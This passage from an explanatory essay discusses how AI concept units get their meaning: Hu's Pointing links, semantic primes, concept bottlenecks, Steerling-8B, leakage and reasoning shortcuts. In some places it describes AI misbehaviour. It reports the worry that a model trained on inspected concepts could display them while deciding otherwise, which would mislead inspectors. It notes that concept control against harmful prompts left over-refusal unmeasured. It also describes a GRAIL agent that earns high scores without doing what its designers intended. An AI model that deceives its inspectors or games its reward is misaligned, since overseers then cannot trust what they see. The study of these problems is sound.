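where Relevance*ᵢ* measures how strongly the event is connected to value *i*. For a person, obtaining money has weight because it leads to getting desired things, which satisfies material desires. Hu wants each Initial Weight to have an ethical justification, and wants experts and the public to help choose them. Anyone who disliked a decision could then trace it back to the values behind it.

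In Hu's example of Pointing, the "smoke" atom points to its cause, "fire", and to the properties "toxic" and "gaseous", the second of which points to "rising" and "diffusing". Hu argues that these links express causes and properties, whereas a neural network has only statistical associations. After McDermott's renaming, A1 points to A2, A3 and A4, and A4 points to A5 and A6. The same structure would fit rain equally well, with "cloud" as the cause, "wet" and "liquid" as properties, and "liquid" pointing to "falling" and "flowing". Nothing shows that the link to A2 is causal and the link to A3 is not, because both are cases of Pointing. Programmers could label some links "cause", but that label could also be replaced with a code. The distinction would survive renaming only if the program used causal links differently, for instance to predict that putting out the fire would stop the smoke.

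Hu intends the system to learn its atoms from sensors, and a "smoke" atom connected to a smoke detector would keep that connection even if someone renamed it. But designers can't guarantee the content of an atom that the system learns. Hu also proposes having people refine 100 to 500 core atoms by hand and language models extract facts about particular objects from text. Those facts would bring in all the uncertainty about what language models' words refer to.

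The same problem limits what an audit could show. An auditor would see a number next to the words "avoidance of harm", but they don't guarantee that the atom responds to harm. Learning also makes auditing harder, because Hu's system strengthens the Pointing links that led to a success. Suppose knowledge and avoidance of harm each have an Initial Weight of 10, and an action has a relevance of 0.5 to the first and −0.4 to the second. Its weight is 5 − 4 = 1. If successful experiments raised the first relevance to 0.8, the weight would rise to 8 − 4 = 4, although nobody had changed an Initial Weight. Auditors would have to check the relevances too, and a large system would have far more of them.

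Hu has tested the design on only two small scenarios. In one, a hungry scholar escaping a fire must choose between scientific notes and canned food. The program gave the notes a weight of 20.80 and the food 0.80, and listed the chains of reasoning behind each number. The other involved alien life whose overall similarity to life on Earth was only 0.106. The program chose to monitor it remotely instead of studying it immediately or retreating.

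The first result shows that people can follow the calculation, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the preference for the notes came from the atoms, links and weights Hu gave the program. Neither test shows that atoms learned from sensors would pick out the right things, or that the method would work with a large library. Hu acknowledges that the design "remains at a conceptual stage".

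### Primes in language models

Language models can now write definitions in semantic primes. Baartmans and colleagues report that linguists have sometimes spent weeks or months on a single paraphrase of this kind. They trained two small models, called DeepNSM, to write them. To get training data, they had a larger model write more than 440,000 candidate paraphrases and kept about 44,000 of the best, nearly all of which they used for training.

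Part of their scoring system measures how closely a paraphrase keeps to the primes:

Legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words.

The other part, substitutability, measures how much the paraphrase helps another language model guess the word when it is blanked out of an ambiguous passage. It also rewards paraphrases that contain no unnecessary lines and don't depend on clues from the passage. The overall score is twice the sum of the two parts, with a maximum of 100. On 149 test words, the larger DeepNSM model averaged 24.6, compared with 22.9 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for ordinary dictionary definitions. In a blind ranking, people put one of the DeepNSM models first 46% of the time and GPT-4o 28% of the time.

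However, dictionary definitions did better on substitutability, scoring 12.14 out of 40 against 7.34 for the larger DeepNSM model. Baartmans and colleagues dismiss this result because the definitions use few primes and are often circular, but only 10% of the definitions contained the word they defined. Even if all of those had scored 40, the others would have averaged about 9, still above DeepNSM's 7.34. Ordinary words therefore seem to have conveyed more of each meaning than the primes did, as one would expect given how hard words are to define. Paraphrases written by experts might do better, since Baartmans and colleagues warn that their models' paraphrases are not fully accurate, and GPT-4o's paraphrase of "rough" sounded more like "pointy".

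The primes did have an advantage in translation. Baartmans and colleagues used Google Translate to translate paraphrases and definitions into five languages with little training data and then back into English. The paraphrases generally changed less than the definitions. For Kinyarwanda, paraphrases from the larger DeepNSM model scored 55.6 on a standard measure of overlap with the original wording, and the definitions scored 35.1. This fits the claim that primes are universal, although the reason may be that common words are easier to translate.

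A model could write good paraphrases without using primes in its own processing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) described internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (July 2026) objects that it is circular to explain emotion in a model by pointing to emotion representations. It tests whether semantic primes act as more basic variables behind emotion in four models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters.

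The researchers could recover the primes from the models' internal states. In one reference model, they steered emotion along a direction based on primes. The effect was about three times as strong and twice as selective as with the best direction based on appraisals (judgements about a situation, such as whether it is unfair). The model also treated a paraphrase in primes as interchangeable with the emotion it described.

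The steering result is stronger evidence than recovery alone because it shows that changing the direction changes what the model does. But the comparison comes from one model, and primes could outperform appraisals without being basic. The model might build its representation of "want" or "bad" out of other states, and then that representation would not be irreducible in Winograd's sense. The model also learned these primes in training, so finding them doesn't show that a designer could install them. Baartmans and colleagues mention a proposal to do that by making primes the dimensions of a model's vectors. Whether a dimension labelled "bad" kept that meaning would then depend on how the model learned to use it.

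## Concept layers trained to match human labels

A concept layer is a layer of a neural network whose units are each named after a human concept and trained to respond to examples of it. A designer who can't define "danger" may still be able to recognise it, and so can collect thousands of examples, mark the ones that involve danger, and train a unit to respond to those.

### The concept bottleneck

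*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turned this idea into a general method. The network has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a knee x-ray, and produces a list of concept scores, *c = g(x)*, for features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second, *f*, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone, *y = f(c)*, which makes the concept layer a bottleneck.

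Training requires examples that come with both the right answer and the right concepts. When the two parts learn together, training minimises

*L* = *L*ʏ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σ*ⱼ* *Lⱼ*(*gⱼ*(*x*), *cⱼ*),

added up over all the examples. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and *λ* determines how much the concepts count. If *λ* is 0, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no reason to match the labels. The two parts can also learn separately, with *f* practising on the correct concepts instead of on *g*'s guesses.

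Suppose *f* calculates severity as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.8 × spurs. For one x-ray, the network scores narrowing as 2 and spurs as 1, which gives a severity of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.0. If 1.0 was the right answer and the loss uses squared errors, the loss before the correction was 0.8² + *λ* × 1² = 0.64 + *λ*. With *λ* = 1, which Koh and colleagues used for x-rays, the error in the spur score adds 1 to the loss, more than the 0.64 from the error in severity. With *λ* = 0.01, which they used for identifying birds, a concept error of the same size would add only 0.01.

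The bottleneck networks were about as accurate as standard ones. On the x-rays, with ten concepts, the jointly trained network had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level severity scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting some of the concept scores, the bottleneck networks became substantially more accurate than the standard ones.

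Such corrections work reliably only if the answer depends on the concepts alone. If *f* also received the x-ray as input, it might still respond to the apparent spur after the radiologist had set the score to 0.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the work of labelling and correcting. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, the image-and-text model, judges how well each fits an image, so the labels are only as reliable as CLIP. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews methods for choosing which concept to correct, and for representing how concepts vary together so that correcting one can also adjust related ones.

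### Labelling a trillion tokens

Ten concepts may be enough for knees, but a language model needs thousands. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Nobody could label its training text by hand, so the company built an automatic process called Atlas:

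1. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long.
2. A language model from the company Mistral wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. For a passage about Pokémon characters going fishing, these included "adventure", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". There were about 14 million different tags in all.
3. Atlas sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. Together with short fixed lists for matters such as tone, this produced 33,732 concepts.
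4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text, and labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The labels are therefore human words that language models chose and applied. The names seem to fit well. Eight people rated how well names fitted the words most characteristic of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The smaller model applied the names less reliably. When the Mistral model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new chunks, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant "moderately present".

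### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B works on blocks of 64 tokens, filling in blanks in any order instead of always writing from left to right. Its 32 layers produce a vector *h* for each position in the text. In an ordinary language model, this vector would go straight to the output stage. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

The first part, *k̂*, is the sum of *kᵢKᵢ* over the supervised concepts, where *kᵢ* is a concept's activation, between 0 and 1, and *Kᵢ* is its learned vector. The second part, *û*, is a similar sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model developed without labels. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts can be active at each position.

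The output stage gives every possible token *y* a score by taking the inner product of *h* with that token's own vector, *W_y*. An inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so

score(*y*) = Σ *kᵢ*(*Kᵢ · W_y*) + Σ *uⱼ*(*Uⱼ · W_y*) + *ε · W_y*,

where *uⱼ* and *Uⱼ* are the activations and vectors of the discovered concepts. Each concept's contribution is now a number that anyone can look up. Suppose the concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.9, and the inner product of its vector with the one for "attorney" is 2. It then contributes 1.8 to the score for "attorney". If the discovered concepts contribute 1.0 and the residual 0.2, the total is 3.0. An operator who sets the activation to 0 and leaves everything else alone reduces the score to 1.2.

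Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. One rewards activations that match Atlas's labels. Because a label applies to a whole chunk and not to particular words, the model calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(chunk) = 1 − Π*ₜ*(1 − *kₜ*),

where *kₜ* is the concept's activation at token *t*. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. The other two losses train the discovered concepts to reproduce what the supervised ones leave out, and discourage them from duplicating the same information. Training also blanks out parts of the residual at random so that the model relies on it less.

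### The share that passes through concepts

All the measurements given here of Steerling-8B's performance, interpretability and steering come from Guide Labs. A separate paper, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), diagrams the model and calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, but this describes how the model is built, not how well it works. Guide Labs has published the model's parameters, so other researchers could repeat the tests.

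Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's output scores, or 89.3% after training to follow instructions. They add up the absolute sizes of the contributions from supervised concepts, discovered concepts and the residual, then calculate the fraction that doesn't come from the residual. Because this fraction combines supervised and discovered concepts, it doesn't show how much of the output passes through concepts that had human labels in training. If the supervised concepts contribute 1, the discovered ones 6 and the residual 1, the share is 7/8, or 87.5%, although the supervised concepts supplied only an eighth of the score. Ignoring signs can also understate the residual's effect. If the contributions are 4, −3 and 1, the share is again 87.5%, but the total is only 2 and the residual supplied half of it.

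An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It sent only the two concept sums to the output stage, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later tested this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and it did considerably worse than a model with the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. The company therefore kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

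### Capability and scale

The comparison models below date from early 2025 or earlier. The training compute figures come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a short post with the same title as the technical report. The two averages use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average on seven benchmarks | Average on six benchmarks after instruction training |
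|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | Not given |
| LLaMA 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other six models, which is respectable given its much smaller compute. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison because it also works by filling in blanks. LLaDA used about twice the compute and scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B before instruction training and 21 points higher afterwards. It is unclear from the table how much of this gap comes from the concept layer, since the models also differ in their data and training methods.

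To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. They found that the layer made performance worse by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale. The compute budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the layer, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with it, which is less than the three orders of magnitude they describe. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these, and the experiments included no version of it without the layer. The claim that concept layers do little harm to the performance of large models is therefore an extrapolation. It has some support, since the trend in the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B and the actual figure was 2.72.

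In the small models, interpretability also improved with compute on all four of the company's measures. Larger models detected the labelled concepts better, kept supervised and discovered concepts more separate, and sent more of each prediction through concepts. The words each concept promoted also fitted its name better. The trend was less smooth during Steerling-8B's training. Supervised and discovered concepts became more entangled in the last third of the main run. Further training partly reversed this, but instruction training then left them more entangled than before.

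### Adding and suppressing concepts

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, an operator adds the concept's vector to the hidden states at positions the model hasn't filled in yet. An early test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2. The score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

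Madsen and colleagues later used 72 random concepts to compare steering with naming and describing the concept in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
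| Steering, after training the model to respond to it | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. At first, roughly a third of concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a problem they associated with rarer concepts. They concluded that the model had never encountered this kind of steering in training, so they added short training phases that included it. Even then, steering only about equalled the earlier result for prompting.

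A model whose outputs are exact sums of concepts may not be easier to control. In the technical report's method, the operator adds the vector several layers before the model forms that sum, and the layers in between can transform it in complicated ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered ordinary language models towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one task but produced an unrelated one when added together. Doubling the strength of a "danger" vector may therefore produce something other than twice as much danger.

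Suppressing a concept raises another difficulty. Subtracting its contribution lowers the scores of the tokens it promotes, but raises those of the tokens it opposes. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company's solution was to subtract only from the tokens that the concept promotes:

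new score(*y*) = score(*y*) − *s* × max(0, *e · W_y*),

where *e* is the concept's vector scaled to length one and *s* is the strength of suppression. It combines this with a push away from the concept in earlier layers. The formula alone makes the model avoid words associated with a concept, which is useful for filtering text but doesn't show that the concept has stopped influencing what the model is trying to write.

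Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied concept control to prompts that asked for harmful material, such as instructions for making weapons. The share that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a better result than the company got by training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples. However, besides suppressing harmful concepts, the method copied in the concept activations that go with the sentence "I cannot help with that". The prompts were all from harmful categories, so the test didn't measure how often the method would make the model refuse a harmless request.

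### Whether the decision is made elsewhere

Soon after the release, simulus objected on the forum LessWrong (*simulus shortform*) that training a model's activations to match labels was an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to display the right concepts while something else determined its decisions.

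Guide Labs can reply that the concepts are part of the sum that produces the output. A probe, by contrast, can recover information that the network never uses. In Steerling-8B, an operator who changes a concept's activation and leaves the rest of the sum alone can calculate the exact change in every token's score.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the residual is defined as *h* − *k̂* − *û*, so the three parts always add up to *h*. If the model had given "tenant-landlord legal relations" an activation of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the residual would have absorbed the difference, and the unedited model would have written the same text. The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. The sum therefore shows what an edit would do to the scores, but not that the model needed the concept to reach its answer.

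A test without the residual is more informative, because the model then has only its concept activations. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts together carry most of the information the output stage needs, although these concepts again include the discovered ones.

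Even this test reveals little about the 32 layers before the concept layer, which may already have determined what the model will write. Most of the supervised concepts are topics, so "Tenant-landlord legal relations" could be active for both an honest and a misleading answer about a lease, and an inspector would see no difference. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. They also distinguish between calculating a unit's effect correctly and describing the unit correctly. For example, a unit labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which is a case of leakage, even though its effect on each score would still be exact.

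### What a label adds to a unit's content

Labels used in training can give a unit a standard for what counts as an error, which a programmer's name for a variable can't. Suppose a network has learned to detect bone spurs from x-rays labelled by radiologists. Its "bone spur" unit would pass McDermott's renaming test. Training adjusted the unit until its output matched the labels, so on teleological theories its function is to detect spurs, or at least what radiologists call spurs, and responding to a flaw in the image is a mistake. In Quigley and Maynard's audit, the unit would have strong authenticity because the network learned it. An evaluator could measure its correlational faithfulness by comparing its scores with radiologists' labels on new x-rays.

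What a unit represents depends on how people applied the label, not on what the word usually means. In the bird experiment, Koh and colleagues found the labels for individual birds noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A unit can predict that label by recognising crows from their beaks, so it may represent species that usually have black wings rather than black wings themselves. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts in the trained bottleneck models it examined did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

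Steerling-8B's labels describe what a passage is about. A "danger" unit trained on such labels would learn to detect writing about danger rather than danger itself. An essay on the history of risk should activate it strongly, while "the third step is loose" might not activate it at all, though only the warning about the step would help the delivery robot. The unit's connection to actual hazards would also be indirect. People wrote about hazards, one language model tagged their writing, a smaller one learned to imitate the tags, and Steerling-8B learned to match the smaller model's tags. Whether the unit refers to hazards themselves depends on the same arguments that apply to any model trained on text.

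The labels also influence what activates a unit more than what the unit then does. A concept's effect on the output comes mainly from learning to predict text. A language model rated how well the tokens each concept promoted most strongly matched the concept's name, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. On Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on the part of the system that uses it, so a unit's effect on the output matters to what it means. If a unit responded to passages about danger but mostly promoted words about insurance, it would be doubtful whether it meant danger.

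The discovered concepts had no labels in training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company infers what each one represents afterwards, from the words it promotes most. If a discovered concept responds to something its name doesn't cover, the name is wrong, because training didn't require the concept to match that name.

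## How a labelled unit can come to carry something else

A unit can agree with its human label on every training example and still not mean the same thing as the label. Researchers have studied two ways this can happen. One is leakage, where a concept unit carries information beyond its label. The other is a reasoning shortcut, where a network's units take on the wrong meanings but the network still gives correct answers in training.

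### An answer hidden in the decimals

Suppose a concept bottleneck sorts photographs into sparrows and airliners, and its only unit has the label "has wings". Both have wings, so the true value is always 1 and can't distinguish them. But the unit outputs a graded score. If sparrows get 0.91 and airliners 0.97, both scores round to 1, and anyone who inspects the unit will conclude that it works. The second part of the network can then learn to answer "airliner" whenever the score is above 0.94, and it will be right every time.

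Joint training favours this arrangement. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct value. Guessing between two equally common answers gives a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The inexact wing scores give a loss of −ln 0.91 = 0.09 for a sparrow and −ln 0.97 = 0.03 for an airliner. They therefore add an average of 0.06 to the concept loss, but can reduce the answer loss by up to 0.69. With the small concept weight that Koh and colleagues used for birds, *λ* = 0.01, the added concept loss is only 0.0006.

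Leakage can also make a correction backfire. If someone raises the sparrow's score from 0.91 to its true value of 1, the network will answer "airliner".

### The first experiments

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found strong signs of leakage in networks that grade arthritis from x-rays. The researchers trained networks with only one of the ten medical concepts at a time. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had a typical error of between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. A single concept score could reduce the error that much only if it carried much more information than its label describes.

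An obvious remedy is to train the concept units before the network learns anything about the answers. In the x-ray experiment, this removed most of the advantage over the true values. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it doesn't always work. They trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both was always 0. A second network then had to use the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. With the true values, it could only have guessed and been right 50% of the time, but with the scores it was right 69% of the time.

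Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the network has learned for the concept, so it reflects the general shape of the digit whether or not the concept applies. Even random concepts with no meaning leaked information in this way.

In another of their experiments, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had labelled units for only two of them. Those two facts determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with a tie counting as half. The two labelled facts differ in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the comparisons are ties, and the best possible score from the true labels is 1 − 0.25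 × 0.5 = 0.875. A network that received the true labels scored exactly that. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two units must have carried the third fact as well.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this remedy ad hoc. It is also incomplete, because ten rounded units can still distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

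### Measuring leakage

Concept-task leakage, one of several measures of leakage, is the information a predicted concept carries about the answer minus the information the concept's true value carries. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and roughly twice that for two designs that represent concepts more richly. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence that the concepts determine the answer.

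*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage differently, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer, and then retraining the network. If the network still does better than guessing, the concept units must be carrying information that didn't come from the labels. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while a design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly in a related test.

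### Whether leakage is always a fault

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. People rarely manage to list every concept a task requires, and a network can't reliably identify reptiles if nobody thought to include "scales". The paper compares two networks that identified bird species, each with 22 labelled concepts. One relied on these alone and was right 47.6% of the time. The other also had 500 unlabelled units and was right 73.3% of the time. It recognised the labelled concepts about as well as the first network did, and for each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most important units were also in the first network's top five.

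This worked because training also penalised answers that were still wrong after someone had corrected all the labelled concepts. Without that penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0 out of five. The extra information was also in separate units, which is less misleading than hiding it in the decimals of the "has wings" value.

Espinosa Zarlenga also applied the penalty to a network with no concept labels for its units to match. Training repeatedly overwrote some ordinary units with the true values of bird concepts, but nothing rewarded the units for matching those concepts by themselves. Surprisingly, their own activations afterwards predicted the concepts fairly well, averaging 0.81 on the measure where guessing scores 0.5. The way the rest of a network uses a unit can therefore influence what the unit responds to, which fits Millikan's view that content depends on the part of a system that uses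 a signal.

But correcting every concept is rarely practical, and correcting only some of them can make the answer worse. Suppose a network calculates the severity of arthritis as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.8 × spurs. The true scores are 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, so the correct severity is 1.8. The network wrongly scores narrowing as 0.4 and spurs as 2, but the errors cancel and it still gets 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8. If a radiologist corrects only the spurs score, the answer falls to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

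Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested how often this kind of harm occurs. They trained networks to identify birds using 50 labelled concepts and the same penalty as Espinosa Zarlenga, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 improved the answers on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the answers at some point became worse on average than with no corrections. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The remaining harm was usually tiny, but an operator who fixes one or two units still can't assume that every true correction will help.

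### When the rules allow the wrong meaning

Unlike a leaking unit, which can still respond to the right thing, a unit in a reasoning shortcut responds to the wrong thing, and the mistake doesn't show in the system's answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied these shortcuts in systems where a neural network recognises concepts and written rules turn them into an answer. People usually label only the answers, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels.

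Let *g* be the true situation and *β*(*g*) the answer that the rules give for it. Let *α*(*g*) be the situation as the network describes it. If the network describes every situation correctly, *α*(*g*) = *g*. It has learned a shortcut if

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data, but *α*(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one.

In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, because the car has to stop for either. It could even swap the two concepts completely and still stop correctly. Engineers then install the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

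| Situation | Swapped network's description | Car's answer | Ambulance's answer in an emergency | Right answer for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, clear road | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Green light, pedestrian | Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light, clear road | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Red light, pedestrian | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car's answers are all correct, so neither training accuracy nor a test on similar streets would show the swap. But the ambulance stops for an empty road and drives at the pedestrian. This is a practical example of the relabelling problem that Newman described, with the traffic rule in place of his relations.

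*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that names make shortcuts easy to overlook. In ordinary programming, a predicate called "pedestrian" means what the programmer defined it to mean, so people expect the same of a learned one. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system obeys a rule, can mislead in the same way. If the learned "pedestrian" predicate actually tracks red lights, a proof that the car always stops when the predicate is active shows that the car stops for red lights, not for pedestrians.

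### Ruling out shortcuts

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) states that avoiding shortcuts requires constraints that allow only one assignment of concepts. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The car's rule has such a symmetry because it treats pedestrians and red lights alike.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the assignments that remain possible. In the driving case, the network could describe each of four situations in four ways, so there are 4⁴ = 256 assignments. The clear road with a green light is the only situation where the car may go, so the network must describe it correctly. It can describe each of the other three in any of the three ways that make the car stop. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that always give the right answer, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The same method shows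 how much each remedy would help.

| Remedy | What people must provide | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car's answers | 27 |
| Require different descriptions for different situations | Nothing more | 6 |
| Also train on the ambulance's rule | The ambulance's answers | 4 |
| Label "pedestrian" in every situation | One concept label per situation | 4 |
| Label both concepts in the three situations that require stopping | Two concept labels for each of those situations | 1 |

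The second remedy needs no labels. Engineers can apply it by training the network to reconstruct each image from its concepts, which is impossible if two situations have the same description. But this leaves six possible assignments, including the complete swap. Training on the ambulance's rule helps as much as labelling pedestrians, because in an emergency the ambulance must stop only for pedestrians. The network could still be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present, but that wouldn't be dangerous under either rule.

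Only the last remedy guarantees the intended meanings, and the number of labels it needs can grow quickly. With 20 yes-or-no concepts there are 2²⁰ situations, or about a million. Designers can reduce the number of labels by giving each concept its own detector, if the concepts are separable in the image. The count also assumes that a network treats all images of the same situation alike, so a real system would need many labelled images of each. Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large and unbiased data sets, and remedies without labels had clear limits in their experiments. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, revised in August 2026, effective remedies that need little labelling are still an open problem.

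A less demanding option is to make the network uncertain when the data can't settle what a concept means. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that many of these systems choose one of the possible assignments of meaning without evidence. Ideally, the network would give them all equal probability. In the driving case, it would be unsure whether a figure in the road was a pedestrian or a red light. The ambulance still wouldn't be useful, but engineers would know which concepts to label.

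### Left and right in GRAIL

Agents that learn from rewards have the same problem. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play three Atari games using rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder". For each spatial concept, a small network used the relative positions of two objects to calculate how far the concept applied. The researchers warn that nothing in this kind of learning stops an agent from swapping "left" and "right". That seems too strong for the ladder rule, since an agent that swapped them would walk away from the ladder and earn nothing. But rewards were rare, so they did little to determine what each concept meant.

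To bring the concepts back towards their intended meanings, Shindo and colleagues had a language model write a short program for each one, such as a general definition of "left of". During training, they compared the agent's version with the program at 2,401 relative positions in a 49 × 49 grid and penalised any disagreement. The table gives average scores on a simplified version of the game *Kangaroo*, in which the player climbs ladders between platforms.

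| Source of the spatial concepts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 |
| Learned from reward and guided by Claude's definitions | 3,625 |
| Written by human experts | 3,683 |

In *Seaquest*, however, guidance from Claude raised the average only from 953 to 981, well within the variation between runs, and guidance from GPT-4o lowered it to 874.

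In *Kangaroo*, performance also improved as the learned concepts moved away from the general definitions. Being left of a ladder is useful only if the ladder is on the same platform, and the agent learned to take that into account. An operator who measured only distance from the dictionary meaning of "left" would have counted this improvement as a fault. Other differences were actual faults. In some agents, "left of ladder" units responded to ladders on other platforms, and in some, "on ladder" units favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it earned a large reward. These faults typically appeared when the penalty for disagreement was too weak.

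In the full version of *Kangaroo*, the agent guided by Claude's definitions had the highest score, 8,155, but it reached the top of the screen only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert-written concepts. A high score was therefore a poor guide to whether the agent was doing what the game's designers wanted, and an even poorer guide to what its units meant.

### Meanings that change during training

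Shindo and colleagues froze the spatial concepts before training on the full games, which kept short-term rewards from changing them. Without such a precaution, a unit that once matched its label may stop matching it. Suppose engineers train the car with pedestrian labels until the unit is right, then continue training on stop-or-go answers alone. All 27 assignments now fit those answers equally well, so this training creates no pressure to change the unit's meaning or to keep it. If a new camera or another training goal changed what the unit responded to, the car could still give correct answers, and nothing would correct the unit.

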